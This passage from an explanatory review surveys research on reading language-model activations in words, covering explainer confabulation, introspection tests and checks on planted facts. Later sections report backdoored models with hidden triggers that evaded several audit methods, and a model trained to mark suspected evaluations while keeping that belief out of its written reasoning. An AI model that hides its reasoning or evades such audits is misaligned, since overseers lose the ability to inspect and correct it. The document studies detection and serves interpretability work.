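*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found a worse trend. As reconstruction improved, unsupported claims and writing faults both tended to increase. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The judge compared claims only with the text up to the activation, so it may have counted some reasonable descriptions of the model's predictions about later text as unsupported.

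A language model that saw only one of these explanations could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. An explanation can therefore contain a lot of information about the activation even if most of its statements are false.

### Starting from false descriptions

Since Claude's guesses provide the warm start, errors in them could persist into the finished NLA. An independent robustness study in July 2026 tested this by corrupting the guesses for NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's released code.

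Reinforcement learning quickly removed irrelevant material. In one version, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the explainer reliably added this sentence to its descriptions, but it stopped within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. When Claude instead wove a love of Carthage into each description, mentions fell to 9% of explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. The length limit probably explains this, since praise for Carthage takes up tokens without helping to distinguish activations.

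False descriptions that varied with the text persisted through reinforcement learning. To write them, Claude identified the relevant features and then stated something related but untrue. The resulting NLA had an FVE of only 0.33 after the warm start, compared with 0.61 for a normal one. After reinforcement learning, it reached 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible, meaning false as statements about the text.

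The normal NLA made a larger share of plausible claims than the NLA that started from falsehoods, but it was still far from reliable. Its share fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. The other NLA's share rose from 0.08% to 0.7%, so reinforcement learning pushed it slightly towards the truth.

The false explanations worked so well partly because some of their content was true. Even when told to make everything up, Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the final paragraph, which describes those words, contributes most to the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The other, false paragraphs may also have helped, because what Claude invented varied systematically with the subject of the text, and the reconstructor could learn that pattern.

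The study used one small, older model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, so its percentages may not apply to larger models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 does much better. About 64% of its claims about themes are plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. But its FVE is 0.61, lower than either Qwen NLA's, so ranking the three NLAs by FVE would nearly reverse their order of truthfulness.

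### Why good reconstruction does not show that the text is true

Reconstruction can be perfect even when every explanation is false. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) for texts about dogs and (0, 1) for texts about cats. The explainer writes "about cats" for the first and "about dogs" for the second, and the reconstructor turns "about cats" into (1, 0) and "about dogs" into (0, 1). The loss is then zero and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1.

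Šekrst and Geld's main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly, because the reconstructor only needs the text to tell activations apart. In Chalnev's results, for example, the reconstructor could use a description alone to find the right activation among 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but one description of a text in which Alice gives apples to Bob had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev also had a language model answer simple questions from the descriptions, such as whether a text was positive, and linear probes on the activations did better on all six tasks.

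A warm start makes a complete swap of dogs and cats unlikely, because both halves begin with the ordinary meanings of words. But the loss doesn't penalize smaller private codes, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports some. Dingeto trained small NLAs on stories made from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. A second reconstructor, trained separately, mostly ignored that wording but still used the true claims, so the false wording was a code between the original pair. The oracle lens limits this risk by freezing its reconstructor.

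Fraser-Taliente's group looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which rules out codes that depend on exact wording or order. But a code that consists of false facts would survive these tests, because Sarah still gives away marbles in a French translation.

The reconstructor can also ignore a claim, in which case the score is the same whether the claim is true or false. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed each to a false alternative, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of them, although the explanations as a whole reconstructed well. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Replacing the content words with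 blanks ruined the reconstruction, but paraphrasing did not. The score seems to depend mainly on the gist of the explanation.

Conversely, a true and informative claim can go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The reconstructor must output a vector of length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation, the lowest possible expected loss is

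2 − 2‖μ‖

Without an explanation, μ is (0, 0) and the loss is 2. The true explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the activations, but the remaining two also average (0, 0), so the loss stays at 2.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards the explainer if the explanation helps remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps, because a noisy vector may be about equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the explanation rules out the second. On Gemma-3-12B, 61% of claims were still contradicted or unsupported by the input text, compared with 78% for an ordinary NLA that they trained on the same model. The explanations were about equally informative. The new reward doesn't measure whether the input text supports the claims either.

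## Does an explanation come from the activation or from the explainer?

Suppose the studied model reads "Alice Moreau moved from Lyon to Boston". A researcher gives an explainer the activation at the last word, asks which country Alice comes from, and gets "France". The studied model may have inferred this while reading and stored it in the activation. But the activation may contain little more than the words themselves, in which case the explainer recovers "from Lyon" and infers the country itself (text inversion). Or the activation may contain only the name, and the explainer guessed from its own knowledge of French surnames. The answer is correct in all three cases.

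Only the first case gives the researcher information about the model that the sentence didn't already show. Researchers call this privileged information, meaning it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. To find out where an answer came from, researchers have to change one possible source and keep the others fixed, for example by withholding the activation or by teaching the two models different facts.

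### Answering without the activation

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests Patchscopes and an explainer trained on LatentQA data on six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations of these methods. It compares them with the unmodified model, which received the input text and the question but no activation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both the studied model and the explainer.

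| Question | Patchscopes | Trained explainer | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 31 | 79 | 82 |
| Country a food comes from | 21 | 45 | 58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 41 | 66 | 59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 73 | 84 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 32 | 67 | 67 |
| Constellation of a star | 28 | 41 | 43 |
| Average | 38 | 64 | 64 |

On a second model, Ministral-8B, the text alone scored 68%, compared with 61% for the trained explainer and 27% for Patchscopes. With Llama, the trained explainer did beat the text on both athlete questions, possibly because the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens, which penalized the unmodified model's wordier answers.

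The explainers had no access to the text, so they must have used some information from the activation. But that information may have been only the name of the country or athlete, with the explainers supplying the rest, as in the earlier example of "France" and "Paris".

The researchers also checked whether activations hold enough of the text for text inversion to work. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from layer 15, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. With the activations of all tokens, the answers were right 64% of the time on average, compared with 61% for the trained explainer at the same layer. Reconstructions from a single activation were much rougher, but about 30% of the answers were still right. Patchscopes got about 10% right with only one attempt at that layer. Explainers could therefore get these scores by recovering the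 text, though this doesn't prove that they do.

### When the two models know different things

To separate a Llama model's knowledge from the explainers', the researchers fine-tuned it on biographies of invented people that the explainers had not seen. Each person had a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. In one version, the facts fitted the names, so a reader could often guess them from the names. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. In a third, they made up the facts as well as the names.

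The trained explainer named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted the names, but 3% of the time after the facts were shuffled. Given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, the explainer produced answers that matched the original, guessable facts better than the ones the model had learned. When everything was made up, both explainers scored zero on all six attributes.

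The zeros are less informative than they look, because the explainer would have had to produce an invented word it had never seen. The shuffled version is a fairer test because it uses real countries and foods. Even in that version, the activations came from the first 15 layers, where the model may not yet have retrieved the facts. Karvonen's activation oracles later did somewhat better on similar biographies, so broader training seems to help.

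The reverse test gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained the explainer on invented biographies, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. When the studied model had also been trained on them, the LatentQA explainer was right 24% of the time on average and Patchscopes 35%. When they replaced the studied model with the original Llama, which had not been trained on the biographies, the scores were 27% and 37%. Llama's activations can't have contained the facts, so the correct answers came from the explainer's training or from guessing. With so few options, a guess is right at least 10% of the time, and Patchscopes gets one guess per layer. Either way, we can't tell from the scores whether the studied model had learned the answer.

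Explainers also appear able to report things they were never taught. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLA explainers trained on four original models to copies of those models fine-tuned for the secret-word game. The explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The explainers' training didn't single out that word, although hints in the text can also give away a word like "moon".

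Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that reading activations can have an advantage over reading the transcript only when a claim is not settled by the transcript, such as a claim about what the model is planning. Those claims are also the hardest to check. Even on claims about the text, an NLA's reconstructor favoured the original explanation over a version with one false claim only 60% of the time in 35 cases. That is not clearly better than chance, and it fits Dingeto's finding that changing a claim rarely affects the reconstruction.

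### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used questions whose answers come from experiments on the studied model instead of from facts about the world. In one task, the explainer received the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature and described which inputs activate it. In another, it predicted whether patching an activation would change the model's output and, if so, what the new output would be. In a third, the model had answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicted what the model would have answered without the hint.

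The researchers trained a copy of the studied model and a different model of similar size as explainers, using the same examples. In the first two rows of the table, the studied model was Llama-3.1-8B and the other explainer was Qwen3-8B. These roles were reversed in the last two rows. The first row gives a language model's ratings of how closely the descriptions matched existing labels. The second applies the feature explainers to whole activations and shows how well their descriptions predict which tokens activate the described direction. The last two rows give the percentage of predictions that were exactly right. All scores are out of 100.

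| Task | Trained copy | Other trained model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| Describing whole activations | 50 | 21 | 43 |
| Predicting the effect of patching | 64 | 54 | 5 |
| Predicting the effect of a hint | 83 | 58 | 9 |

The trained copy did best on every task and needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score for describing features, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

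But the explainer doesn't have to be a copy of the studied model. Llama-3-8B, the studied model's previous version, described features and whole activations about as well as the copy did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 13 on whole activations when it learned from scratch how to convert the smaller model's vectors, but 34 when the researchers first fitted the conversion to align the two models' activations. Even the untrained copy beat the trained Qwen on whole activations. Similar representations therefore seem to matter more here than size or training.

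Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, explain the advantage in much the same way. A model learns to compute with its own activations, so it should read them more easily than another model's, even without any special ability to examine itself. Converting the other model's activations well enough should then remove most of the advantage. When Ministral explained Llama's activations in the earlier factual tests, the LatentQA explainer's average accuracy fell from 64% to 8%. However, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a separate adapter for each studied model and reports results across model families that are competitive with self-explanation.

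The results on the hint task need a different explanation, because the explainer receives only text. A copy of the studied model tends to choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions, so it can predict the studied model's answer by working out its own. This is useful, but the copy doesn't read the studied model's activations.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. The factual tests show that a correct answer can come from the input text and the explainer's knowledge. The feature and patching tasks largely avoid this problem, because a feature direction comes with no input text to recover, and a model doesn't learn the effect of a patch from reading about the world. These tasks show that explainers can learn to extract information about features and patch effects, and that a copy of the model being explained learns to do so best.

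However, they never gave the copy and the studied model conflicting knowledge. If an explainer fills gaps with its own knowledge, a copy will fill them correctly more often because it has the same knowledge as the studied model. Part of the copy's advantage could therefore come from the gap-filling that the biography tests exposed. A stricter experiment would change the studied model after training the explainer and check whether the explanations change too.

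### Asking a model about an injected concept

Researchers can also ask the studied model about its own activations, without a separate explainer. They add a known concept to the activations so they can check the model's answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought", added the direction for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

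Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself, because steering also makes the word "bread" more likely when the model names a thought, as in the earlier "lightning" example. The yes-or-no answer is harder to explain this way, because the direction for "bread" doesn't obviously favour "yes". Lindsey requires that the model represent the fact that it has the thought, not just put the thought into words, but says the experiments support this only indirectly. The models also gave details nobody could check, such as that the injected thoughts were unusually intense, and Lindsey warns that they may have made these up.

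In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent responses, and in none of the 30 runs without an injection. But it named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. Three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", and wrong guesses in general tended to be common, concrete words unrelated to the injected concept.

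Other results separate detection from naming. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the models began to answer, detection hardly changed, but the models named the right concept much less often, especially with injections in later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the answer than wrong ones. They conclude that the models detect something unusual without identifying it, and that continued injection then pushes some answers towards the right word.

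Some of the detection may still reflect a bias towards answering "yes". At one setting, Qwen under injection answered "yes" in 29% of coherent responses when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered "yes" more often when asked about its own thoughts. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself.

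*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism in Gemma3-27B that fits this account. Features soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends mostly on other parts of the network, in later layers. The version of Gemma without chat training reported an injection in 42% of runs that had none, about as often as in runs with one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to distinguish runs with an injection from runs without one appeared when training began to compare preferred and rejected answers.

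Chat training may also hide some of this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. If a chat model answers "no", that is therefore poor evidence that it detected nothing.

An independent attempt to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B failed. In 400 trials, the model never gave a coherent answer that both reported the injection immediately and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald did find detection in the same model, and the choice of layers may explain the difference. The failed attempt used mainly layer 84 of 126 and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. Lederman and Mahowald had their best results at layer 30, where Llama detected 32% of injections. At layer 70 it detected 4%, and at layer 80 it named the right concept in only 0.7% of coherent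 responses. At that rate, 400 trials would yield about three correct names, even without requiring an immediate report. The attempt also used just two concepts and a compressed version of the model, so it is weak evidence about what Llama can do with injections in earlier layers.

Smaller models seem to fail at reporting changes to their own computation. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether something had altered their computation. Their answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the activations of two of the models did contain this information, since linear probes on them detected the alteration with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes was almost perfect.

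Singh and colleagues question whether even successful detection involves introspection. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B often reported this as an injected thought. When it had to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, its accuracy was close to chance. It may have detected only that something was odd, regardless of the cause.

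They raise a similar objection to experiments in which a model is given example sentences with labels computed from its own activations, then has to label new sentences. In one version of the task, a simple classifier given only the input embeddings did about as well as the model, so the model's success need not mean that it monitors those activations. In another version, they made the labels arbitrary so that the meaning of the sentences no longer helped, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label.

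A disturbance may be easy to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations on one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, before any chat training, which sentence it was. The model was right 90% of the time when the disturbance came at the first layer, but only 38% when it came six layers later. With first-layer disturbances, a linear probe on the activation just before the answer reached 99%. The same kind of probe reached 37% even when the network had random weights, compared with 11% by chance. A strong disturbance leaves a trace that spreads through the network almost automatically, and a model could learn to report this trace without being able to report anything else about its computation.

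### For and against using a copy as the explainer

The advantages of using a copy are mainly practical. It already represents things along the same directions as the studied model, so it needs less training and handles whole activations much better than an unrelated model does. However, its mistakes are hard to notice. Suppose the studied model tends to associate the surname Moreau with Belgium, but relies on "Lyon" when it processes the sentence about Alice and represents her as French. A copy that ignores the activation and answers from association will output "Belgium". This fits everything the researcher knows about the model, so they have little reason to doubt it. An unrelated explainer would be more likely to give a different answer and lead the researcher to check.

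Training an explainer on the studied model's own activations can also create blind spots. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game, then trained activation oracles on these copies and on the original. The oracle trained on the original named the studied copy's secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret word, and only 35% for those trained on a copy with the same word.

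A linear probe could still find the secret word inside the oracles that failed to output it, and undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the word much more likely to appear in the answer. The oracle probably learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present throughout training but never helped to answer the training questions. The experiment covered five words and one base model, and the differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret.

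The 94% is also some of the best evidence that an explainer can draw on the activation itself. It is an average over five situations, so the oracle must have scored at least 70% in each. One situation used replies on unrelated topics and another used deliberately uninformative text, so in those two neither the text nor the oracle's own knowledge could have supplied the word.

An explainer trained on the original model therefore seems safer for auditing a fine-tuned model than one trained on the fine-tuned model itself. It shares most of the fine-tuned model's representations but could not have learned to ignore what fine-tuning added. It will still share any errors the original model had, which an explainer from another model family is more likely to reveal.

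## Testing readings against causes and planted facts

Even a well-chosen explainer can't establish that the model uses the features described in an explanation. Patching, steering and ablation can test this. Many features vary together in ordinary text, so a readout of "Spanish" could reflect any of those that set Spanish text apart. When researchers change one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone, any change in the output must result from changing that direction. They can also plant a fact in a model and check whether a tool finds it. Both kinds of test can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the readout.

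### When an intervention is circular

Researchers choose many lens directions precisely because they affect a word. If u_w is the row of W_U for word w, adding αu_w to the final activation raises the score of w, before normalization, by

α u_w · u_w = α‖u_w‖²

This is positive in any model, including one with random weights. The J-lens extends the same property to earlier layers. Adding α J_ℓᵀ u_w at layer ℓ changes the final score of w, on average, by about

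u_w · J_ℓ (α J_ℓᵀ u_w) = α‖J_ℓᵀ u_w‖²

If a researcher steers along the J-lens direction for "rugby" and the model outputs "rugby", the experiment confirms that the average derivative is a fair approximation at that steering strength, but it doesn't show that the model was using "rugby" to compute anything.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, ran a test with this problem. They used the logit lens to estimate when a model settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. To check that the lens had found something that matters, they took the unembedding direction of the answer token, d, with length 1, and subtracted it from the activation:

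h′ = h − α (h · d) d

The component left along d is (1 − α)(h · d), which is zero when α = 1. When α = 10, the component is reversed and nine times its original size. Near the output, this reversal greatly lowers the answer's score, however the model arrived at the answer.

Li and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one with the largest effect, which they acknowledge may overstate the result. The biggest change was in a 32-billion-parameter model's answers to 20 planning problems, 55% of which switched between right and wrong. The effect peaked in the late layers, as it would if the experiment mainly lowered a word's score.

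A test is less circular when it measures something other than the word that defines the direction. The earlier swap of "spider" for "ant" did this, since it changed the number of legs in Claude's answer and nobody had chosen either direction for its effect on numbers. Another way to reduce circularity is to compare different parts of the same representation.

### Which part of a concept the model can report

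*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes such a comparison. Gurnee and colleagues call the directions J_ℓᵀ u_w J-lens vectors, and define the J-space as all sums of a small number of these vectors with positive weights. To get a vector for each concept, they prompted the model with "Tell me about" that concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They then approximated each concept vector with 16 J-lens vectors. This approximation, the J-space part, accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance.

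The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. In the activations, they replaced the model's choice with another item, for example soccer with rugby. When they used pure J-lens vectors for the swap, the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. The rate was 59% when they swapped only the J-space parts of the two concept vectors, and 5% when they swapped only the remaining parts. Results were similar when they injected a concept and asked the model what thought it detected. The remaining part produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

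The researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, which affects how to interpret these numbers. If the two parts are roughly perpendicular, a part with 6.5% of the variance has about √0.065 ≈ 0.25 of the vector's length, so the rescaling made it about four times stronger than it naturally is. The experiment therefore shows that these directions have a large effect for their size, but not that 6.5% of a concept vector produces most of the effect at its normal strength.

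Second, Gurnee and colleagues note that some link between the J-lens and what the model says follows from how they constructed the lens. The J-space part consists of directions selected for making words more likely, and the test counts words, so the construction accounts for part of the result. Still, the remaining part could have affected the answer by some other route, and it almost never did.

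They also tested whether the remaining part's small effect came through the J-space. When they held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values at every position and layer, the effect in the swap test fell to zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the last layers the J-lens vector for a word is nearly the word's row in W_U, so fixing that coordinate nearly fixes the word's score.

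A tool that reads only words misses most of what an activation contains. J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in whole activations. Some of the rest is information that the model uses but the readout doesn't show. For example, Claude read a passage that led up to an adjective. When the task was to predict the next word, Claude correctly gave an adjective ("unacceptable"). Grammatical information guided that prediction, but "adjective" didn't appear in the J-lens readout. When the task was to name the part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

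An NLA may recover some of this content. In *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, Viswanath split concept vectors in the same way on Llama-3.3-70B and injected the parts separately. The model never named a concept from the non-J-space part alone, while the NLA named it almost every time and gave no false positives in four control conditions. When Viswanath combined the J-space part of one concept with the non-J-space part of another, the model named only the first concept, while the NLA named both.

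The NLA's success isn't very surprising. If the J-space part holds about a tenth of the variance, the rest has a cosine similarity of about √0.9 ≈ 0.95 with the complete concept vector, so the NLA received almost the whole vector. The boundary between the two parts is also gradual. The non-J-space part raised the log-probability of the concept's word by 21, multiplying its probability by about a billion, though the model still never said the word. As Viswanath allowed more directions into the J-space part, the model's ability to report the concept rose smoothly. The concepts were injected artificially, so the NLA might do worse on content that arises naturally.

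### Vectors that steer but do not decode

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied the function vectors mentioned earlier, which steer a model without decoding to relevant words. To make one, researchers take the average activation on prompts that include examples of a task, such as naming capitals or forming plurals, and subtract the average on prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a new prompt makes the model perform the task.

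Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of the resulting answers were correct. The logit lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the correct answer was among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time. Both succeeded in 58 combinations, only steering in 10, only the lens in 3, and neither in 1. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 gave the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens found it at most 5.6% of the time.

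A simplified tuned lens, which could rescale and shift individual entries but not mix them, made almost no difference. A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In the other five, neither the lenses nor the probe decoded it.

Three of those five cases involve the colours of objects, where the probe could hardly have succeeded. The right colour was in its top ten predictions 82% to 88% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels reached 88% to 99%, because there are few colours and predicting the common ones is usually enough. Nadaf was right not to count the probe's high scores as successes, but failing to beat such a high baseline doesn't show that the colour is missing from the activation.

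The comparison also favours steering because the lens was counted as correct only if the answer was the next token, whereas steering could produce it anywhere in the first few tokens of the reply. When the task was to name a word's first letter, the right letter could appear within three tokens by chance.

The main lens readings come from runs without the function vector. If the vector specifies the task, the activations need not contain the answer before steering. Nadaf also read the activations after steering. In the chat version of Mistral, the lens then found object colours 91.8% of the time, up from 1.2%. In base Llama, it still found capitals at most 7.8% of the time.

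Even function vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy produced fragments such as "deo" and "aber" when passed through the unembedding. On average, at most 3.5% of their top 50 tokens were correct outputs for the task. A vector that means something like "form the past tense" need not resemble any particular past-tense verb, so an unreadable vector may still steer the model well.

### Planted facts and why they can be easy to read

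When researchers plant a fact in a model, they know what a tool should find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice or a secret word. They ran each model and its original version on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer. When they used Patchscopes to turn this average into tokens, 20% to 80% of the top tokens at the best position were relevant to the planted subject.

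An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had learned. With these readouts, some steered replies and up to five test prompts, it identified the general subject for 91% of the models. The best agent without the readouts did so for 39%, although it could send 50 prompts.

The explanation seems to be overfitting. Every training example shares the same subject, so the model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. Predictions got worse on the training texts in all three models they tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts made the traces much weaker, although one model learned the false facts less well. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left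 little or no readable trace.

So a tool that finds a planted fact may be detecting a subject that is present in every activation and easy to sum up in a word. Knowledge that a model picks up from varied training data, or works out for one prompt, is probably harder to find. Six of the 33 models were secret-word models, which many tests of activation oracles use, so high scores on those tests may not carry over to ordinary knowledge.

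A tool can also detect the training rather than the hidden behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* gave copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. One behaviour was to bring up whales. Each tool compared the altered model with the original and ranked about 72,600 words. When the tools read the difference in activations, the best-ranked whale-related word was 131st for the logit lens, 107th for Patchscopes, 22nd for the J-lens, and 2nd for the clustered J-lens. These ranks help compare the tools, but a real auditor would not know in advance to look for whale-related words.

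For each behaviour, the researchers also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In the whale case, no method ranked whale words high for the control. In another case, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked high in readouts of the change in weights. In one version of this experiment, these words ranked just as high for the control, so the readout showed that training had affected refusals but did not show that a trigger switched them off. Some altered models also evaded whole families of methods, and no method withstood every kind of evasion.

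In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that add the sign § to a reply whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to leave such beliefs out of its written reasoning. When they stated in a system prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of replies on every dataset.

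The tools had to predict from earlier activations whether the sign would appear. Donnelly and colleagues built them all on the original model, so none of them could have learned what the sign meant. The table shows how well the best version of each tool separated replies with the sign from replies without it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Tool | Real user conversations | Reasoning problems | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
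|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.717 |
| Linear probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.632 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying awareness of evaluations. None of the tools is reliable, and these scores somewhat overstate their performance because they are the best results from 22 ways of scoring the J-lens, 10 probes and 18 ways of scoring the oracle. Without the oracle's training, the same model reached a median of 0.580 with its own best scoring method. On the reasoning problems, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.973, so a tool could do well there by detecting only the wording.

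One direction steered the model well but was useless as a probe. Adding it on a set of harmful requests raised the share of replies with the sign from 5% to 41%, but its median detection score was 0.485.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the label. The model used the sign mainly for prompts that looked like exam questions and rarely in tasks with software tools, even when the system prompt announced an evaluation. A missing sign therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't suspect an evaluation. But Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy setting in several respects, since the cues are conspicuous and the sign itself expresses the belief.

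### Agreement between tools

Researchers often support a reading by showing that a second tool gives the same result. Li and colleagues did this for their estimates of when a model settles on an answer. The logit lens and Patchscopes agreed on 75.6% of reasoning steps at middle depth and 74.7% at the final layer. The logit lens and the tuned lens agreed on at least 99.2%.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks. At middle depth, there were no steps where only the logit lens found the answer, so all the disagreement came from steps where only Patchscopes did. The numbers would be the same if the logit lens had never found the answer at that depth, because it would then agree with Patchscopes on exactly the 75.6% of steps where Patchscopes found nothing either. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of agreement:

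κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If one tool never finds anything, both are 0.756 and kappa is 0. Li and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign that the logit lens is cautious. Another possibility is that the further layers in Patchscopes computed some of the answers.

All three tools also end in the same unembedding, so they can share errors. If two tools are each wrong on 10% of readings and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%. If the errors come from a shared part, both are wrong on the same 10%, and their agreement adds no evidence. The tuned lens and the logit lens also share the normalization and differ only in a learned map that changes little near the output, so they could hardly disagree there.

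Another of Li and colleagues' tests is better evidence because it measures the model's final answers. When they cut the written reasoning short at steps where the answer seemed to have settled, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut it at random steps. The text after the settled steps was apparently less necessary. However, these steps may tend to come later in the reasoning, which would also have given the model more text to work with.

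### Controls to look for

These checks rule out many of the simpler explanations for a good result:

- The researchers compare the tool with the best baseline that doesn't use activations, and decide beforehand how large an improvement counts. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, required a gain of 0.05. Their probe for wrong answers scored 0.81, but a classifier that used only features of the text scored 0.77 to 0.78, so the probe missed the target.
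- They choose the layer, token position, word list and scoring method on separate data, and report how many combinations they tried.
- They show how often the tool reports a concept when it is absent. For a planted fact, this includes a control model trained on the same prompts without the hidden behaviour.
- For a trained probe, they check that the version trained on shuffled labels leaves room for improvement.
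- They compare an intervention with an equally large change in another direction that the model actually uses. A random direction can be too easy to beat, because the model may barely respond to it. Minder and colleagues instead used the difference between two of the model's own activations.
- They report every intervention strength they tried, and measure an outcome other than the word that defines the direction.
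- They confirm the reading with a tool that doesn't share the borrowed component, and check that the result doesn't depend on how they trained the tool. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same activations in different ways. One tended to give higher scores to reasoning that had gone irrecoverably wrong partway through than to reasoning that could still have been rescued, and the other did the reverse.
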